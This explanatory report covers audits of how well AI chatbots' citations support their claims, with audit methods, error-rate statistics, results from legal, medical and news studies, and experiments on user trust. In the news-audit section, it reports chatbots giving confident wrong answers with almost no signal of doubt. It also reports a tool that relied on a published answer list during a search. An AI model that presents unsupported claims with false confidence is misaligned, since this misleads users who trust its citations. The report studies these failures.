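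Answers also change from day to day. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and in a handful of cases a chatbot clearly contradicted itself over time. Auditors who ask each question only once can't detect such contradictions.

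Access to a university library login can matter more than the choice of model. Al Kalbani and colleagues asked two coding agents to search for the 102 articles on the Spanish plume. OpenAI's Codex found 42 without a login and 82 with one, while Anthropic's Claude Code went from 15 to 79. The user's location may also matter. Suzgun and colleagues sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have steered the chatbots toward English sources when the question was in Hindi.

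### Saving pages and labeling claims

Web pages change and disappear, so an auditor who opens the links a month later may judge different text. Some links are also hard to trace. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the Gemini models cited redirect addresses that a program could not resolve to the underlying page. The auditor should record "could not open the page" separately from "the page does not support the claim", because a page behind a paywall may still support the claim.

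Keeping the uncited claims in the list prevents a system from looking perfect by citing only its safest statements. A program can do most of the checking of quotations. Al Kalbani and colleagues used a script that searched for each quotation on the page the tool cited and then in the whole article, ignoring hyphenation and spacing. Of the 94 quotations that NotebookLM reproduced exactly, only 42 were on the page it cited.

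Judging whether a source supports a claim requires more than one human judge. The same researchers gave two experts essays by three AI tools, with the tools' names removed and the citations formatted uniformly. The experts rated each essay for qualities such as accuracy and insight. The first expert's ratings alone would have produced a clear winner, with an average of 4.32 out of 5 for Claude Code's essay and 3.34 for Codex's, but the second expert gave them 2.82 and 2.92.

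Agreement also depends on what the labelers are deciding. When Suzgun and colleagues had three models grade free-text answers as right or wrong, all three agreed 94.7% of the time, but when three models had to choose among eight reasons for an error, all three agreed only 54.5% of the time. An audit should therefore report agreement for each kind of label. If a model judge labels the remaining claims, auditors can also use the sample that people labeled to correct for the judge's mistakes.

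### What a clean result proves

Suppose two pharmacists check 300 independent claims from a hospital's system and find no unsupported ones. If the true rate of unsupported claims is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate of unsupported claims is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. At 1%, a system that writes 10,000 claims a day would produce 100 unsupported ones daily.

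After a clean sample of $n$ claims, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 claims. A few failures raise the limit quickly:

| Unsupported claims found in 300 | Measured rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

These limits assume independent claims. If the 300 claims come from 15 answers with 20 claims each, and the correlation between errors in the same answer is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 62 independent claims. If the audit finds no errors, the upper limit is then about 4.7%. Checking a few claims from each of many answers is better for estimating the error rate per claim, but estimating the rate per answer requires checking every claim in each answer.

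### Search engines, medical answers and legal tools

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) was the first large audit of this kind and is now mainly of historical interest. People judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations.

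Wu and colleagues got similar results for models from around 2024 when they used SourceCheckup, an automated method, to check medical answers. They tested seven models on 800 questions. The cited sources did not fully support about 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model. Doctors checked a sample of the automated verdicts.

Tests of legal research tools led to a dispute over what the vendors had promised. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, which first appeared in 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The rate was about 17% for Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and about 33% for the AI research tool in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw.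 The advertisement and the test results could both be correct, because a link can lead to a real case that the answer misreads.

The two systems with rates of 17% also differed greatly in how often they gave complete answers. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so its rate among complete answers was above 40%.

Thomson Reuters objected that the first version of the study had tested Practical Law instead of the Westlaw tool, and then gave the researchers access to Westlaw. It also said that its own tests, on the kinds of questions its customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy. Its emphasis on customers' questions is reasonable, since the researchers deliberately included some questions with false premises. But outsiders can't easily evaluate a vendor's figure without seeing the questions and the labels. LexisNexis has said that its promise covers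 linked citations, not perfect answers.

In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI reported accuracy of about 80% for three other legal research tools and for ChatGPT. In the 2026 test by Das and colleagues, a fifth of a GPT-5 system's answers on data protection law contained at least one unsupported claim. That share is close to the lower failure rate in the study by Magesh and colleagues, but the systems, the law and the definition of a failure all differed.

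### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller and colleagues, at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested 14 models in 2026 as research agents that search the web and write reports with links. A program paired each sentence with its links and opened the pages. A model judge decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows eight of the models.

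| Model | Links that work | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

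For the 11 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A reader who only checks that a link opens or that the page is on topic would miss most of the faults.

The last column measures whether the cited pages support the sentences, though the paper calls this "factual accuracy". It probably understates how well the reports as a whole were supported. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that needed two pages could fail twice even if the pages supported it together. The parser also extended citations to earlier uncited sentences, which may have paired some sentences with the wrong page.

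Cutting long pages could have lowered the scores further. When checking topic, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for checking facts, but it doesn't say the judge saw the whole page either. If the same limit applied, the judge would have counted evidence further down a page as missing. Anyone reusing these figures should ask Onweller and colleagues about this first.

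The number of questions is also unclear. The paper reports 130, but the rates at which models produced a report with citations include 83.3% and 96.7%, which are possible with 30 questions but not with 130. The three open models succeeded 17% to 40% of the time, so their scores may be based on only five to twelve reports each.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make:

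| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic. Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6, an average of 42 points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 42% on average". GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%.

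The paper gives neither sample sizes nor confidence intervals for this experiment. The smallest sample that fits both of Opus 4.6's results at 50 calls, 98.0% for links and 61.2% for facts, is 49 pairs of sentences and links. With 49 pairs, the 95% interval around 61.2% would be about 47% to 74%, so the decline for Opus 4.6 could be partly chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be explained by chance. Even if its 78.6% came from only 14 pairs, 11 of them correct, the lower end of the interval would be about 50%, far above the 16.7% it fell to.

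Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because a model that searches more may also write longer reports with more detailed claims, which are harder to support. Auditors should test a product at the search depth its users get, since a test with two searches could badly overestimate the reliability of a long report.

### Audits of news answers

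CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. In February 2025, researchers gave eight search tools an excerpt from each of 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signaled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers where the free versions declined.

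Few people use a chatbot this way, and the researchers ran each query only once. They also used only excerpts whose source appeared in Google's first three results. The test therefore shows that the tools failed at a task a search engine could do, but it doesn't measure how the two compare in general. OpenAI and Microsoft responded without addressing the findings, and the other companies did not respond.

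The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC using questions from real audiences. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing issue in 31%. Sourcing issues included claims that the cited source did not support, missing sources and unverifiable sourcing.

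In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a serious source and linked to another news organization's video, which contained none of the information in the answer.

Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. Without Gemini, the overall rates would have been about 34% for any significant issue and 18% for sourcing. The headline figure depends heavily on which products the auditors included. The questions also included a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few users would make. The raters worked for the broadcasters, which have a stake in how assistants treat their journalism.

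The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July article about an EBU event, still relies on the 2025 figures, although the answers behind them were by then a year old.

In a newer audit, the company Forum AI put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and evaluated 12,542 answers, according to its *Introducing NewsBench*. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI says in The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were also the most likely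 to contain buried errors. The benchmark uses the company's own software to estimate how a panel of experts would rate an answer, so these figures depend on how accurate those estimates are.

Suzgun and colleagues told six chatbots to cite any source they consulted, then compared how often each one cited a source with how often it was right.

| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
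| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.31. With only six chatbots, it would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. Counting citations would have been a poor way to choose among these six, but this result can't rule out a relationship among chatbots in general.

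More than 70% of the errors in this study came from the search. The chatbots either found nothing relevant or found a different source with different details. One question came from a BBC Hindi report that put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors. Chatbots answered from English sources, which gave 10% to 12%. Such an answer would pass a check against the page it cites but count as wrong in this audit.

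### Models from mid-2026

The literature search that Al Kalbani and colleagues ran in July and August 2026 is one of the few audits that cover products based on newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The five tools they scored and the three essays cited no invented articles, a clear improvement over models that cite from memory. Two of the search reports gave wrong titles for real articles. NotebookLM reported one article that does not exist, but they did not score its search because it had used the published answer list.

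Gemini Deep Research reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so the rest could not be audited. The essays also contained errors that a citation check would miss. One essay described the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer.

The clinical guideline study also tested Claude Opus 5, but it gave the model the passages to use. Its results therefore don't measure how often a public product that does its own searches cites pages that don't support its claims.

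### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The audits' headline figures look comparable when they appear side by side:

| Audit | Date | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2023 | A sentence without full support from its citations | 48.5% on average |
| Magesh and colleagues | 2024 | A legal answer that is wrong or misuses a source | 17% to 33% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | A medical response without full support | about 50% to 90% |
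| CJR | February 2025 | A query with a wrong answer about an article's origin | over 60% |
| EBU | May and June 2025 | A news answer with a significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | February 2026 | A wrong choice among five options | 4% to 31% |
| Bloomberg, on Forum AI | May 2026 | An election answer with a factual error | nearly 36% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 2026 | A sentence that one linked page does not support | 23% to 61% for closed models |

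The products, questions, judges and unit of count differ from row to row, so the rates don't show that chatbots are better at law than at medicine, or that they got worse between February and May 2026. The unit alone can change the rate greatly. In the four-sentence answer about the asthma drug, for example, the citations support the trial result and the maker's head office in Denmark, but not the claim about children, and the price has no citation.

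| Unit of count | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cited documents that do not exist | 0 of 3 | 0% |
| Cited sentences without support | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| All sentences without support | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Pairs of one sentence and one document, judged separately | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported sentence | 1 of 1 | 100% |

The 80% figure arises because the sentence about Denmark needs two documents to support it, and a strict judge would reject each one alone. Comparisons are much more reliable within a single audit, where every product gets the same questions and the same judge. Even then, small differences may be due to chance. Perplexity's error rate of 37% in the test that CJR published comes from 200 queries, so its 95% interval runs from about 31% to 44%.

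### Whether readers check

A citation that fails to support its claim does less harm if readers open it and notice, but surveys suggest that many don't open citations. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In separate BBC research cited in the EBU report, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

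Experiments give better evidence than surveys because they vary the citations and measure the effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Yifan Ding, Matthew Facciani and colleagues showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

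People who opened the citations trusted the answers less. But participants chose whether to open them, so they may have checked because they already doubted the answers.

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found the same effect in *Human Trust in AI Search*, a 2025 randomized experiment with a nationally representative US sample. Even wrong or invented links and citations raised trust in AI search results. Highlighting the system's confidence in its statements made people less willing to trust and share them, whether the stated confidence was high or low.

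*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. A bad citation to a respected newspaper could therefore mislead more people than one to an unknown website.

Checking a single citation gives little protection. If one of an answer's 20 citations is bad, a reader who opens one at random has a 5% chance of picking it. Operators that count on readers to catch errors should test whether readers do. They can measure how often readers open citations, then give volunteers answers in which some links lead to real pages that don't support the claim, and count how many of those links the volunteers report.
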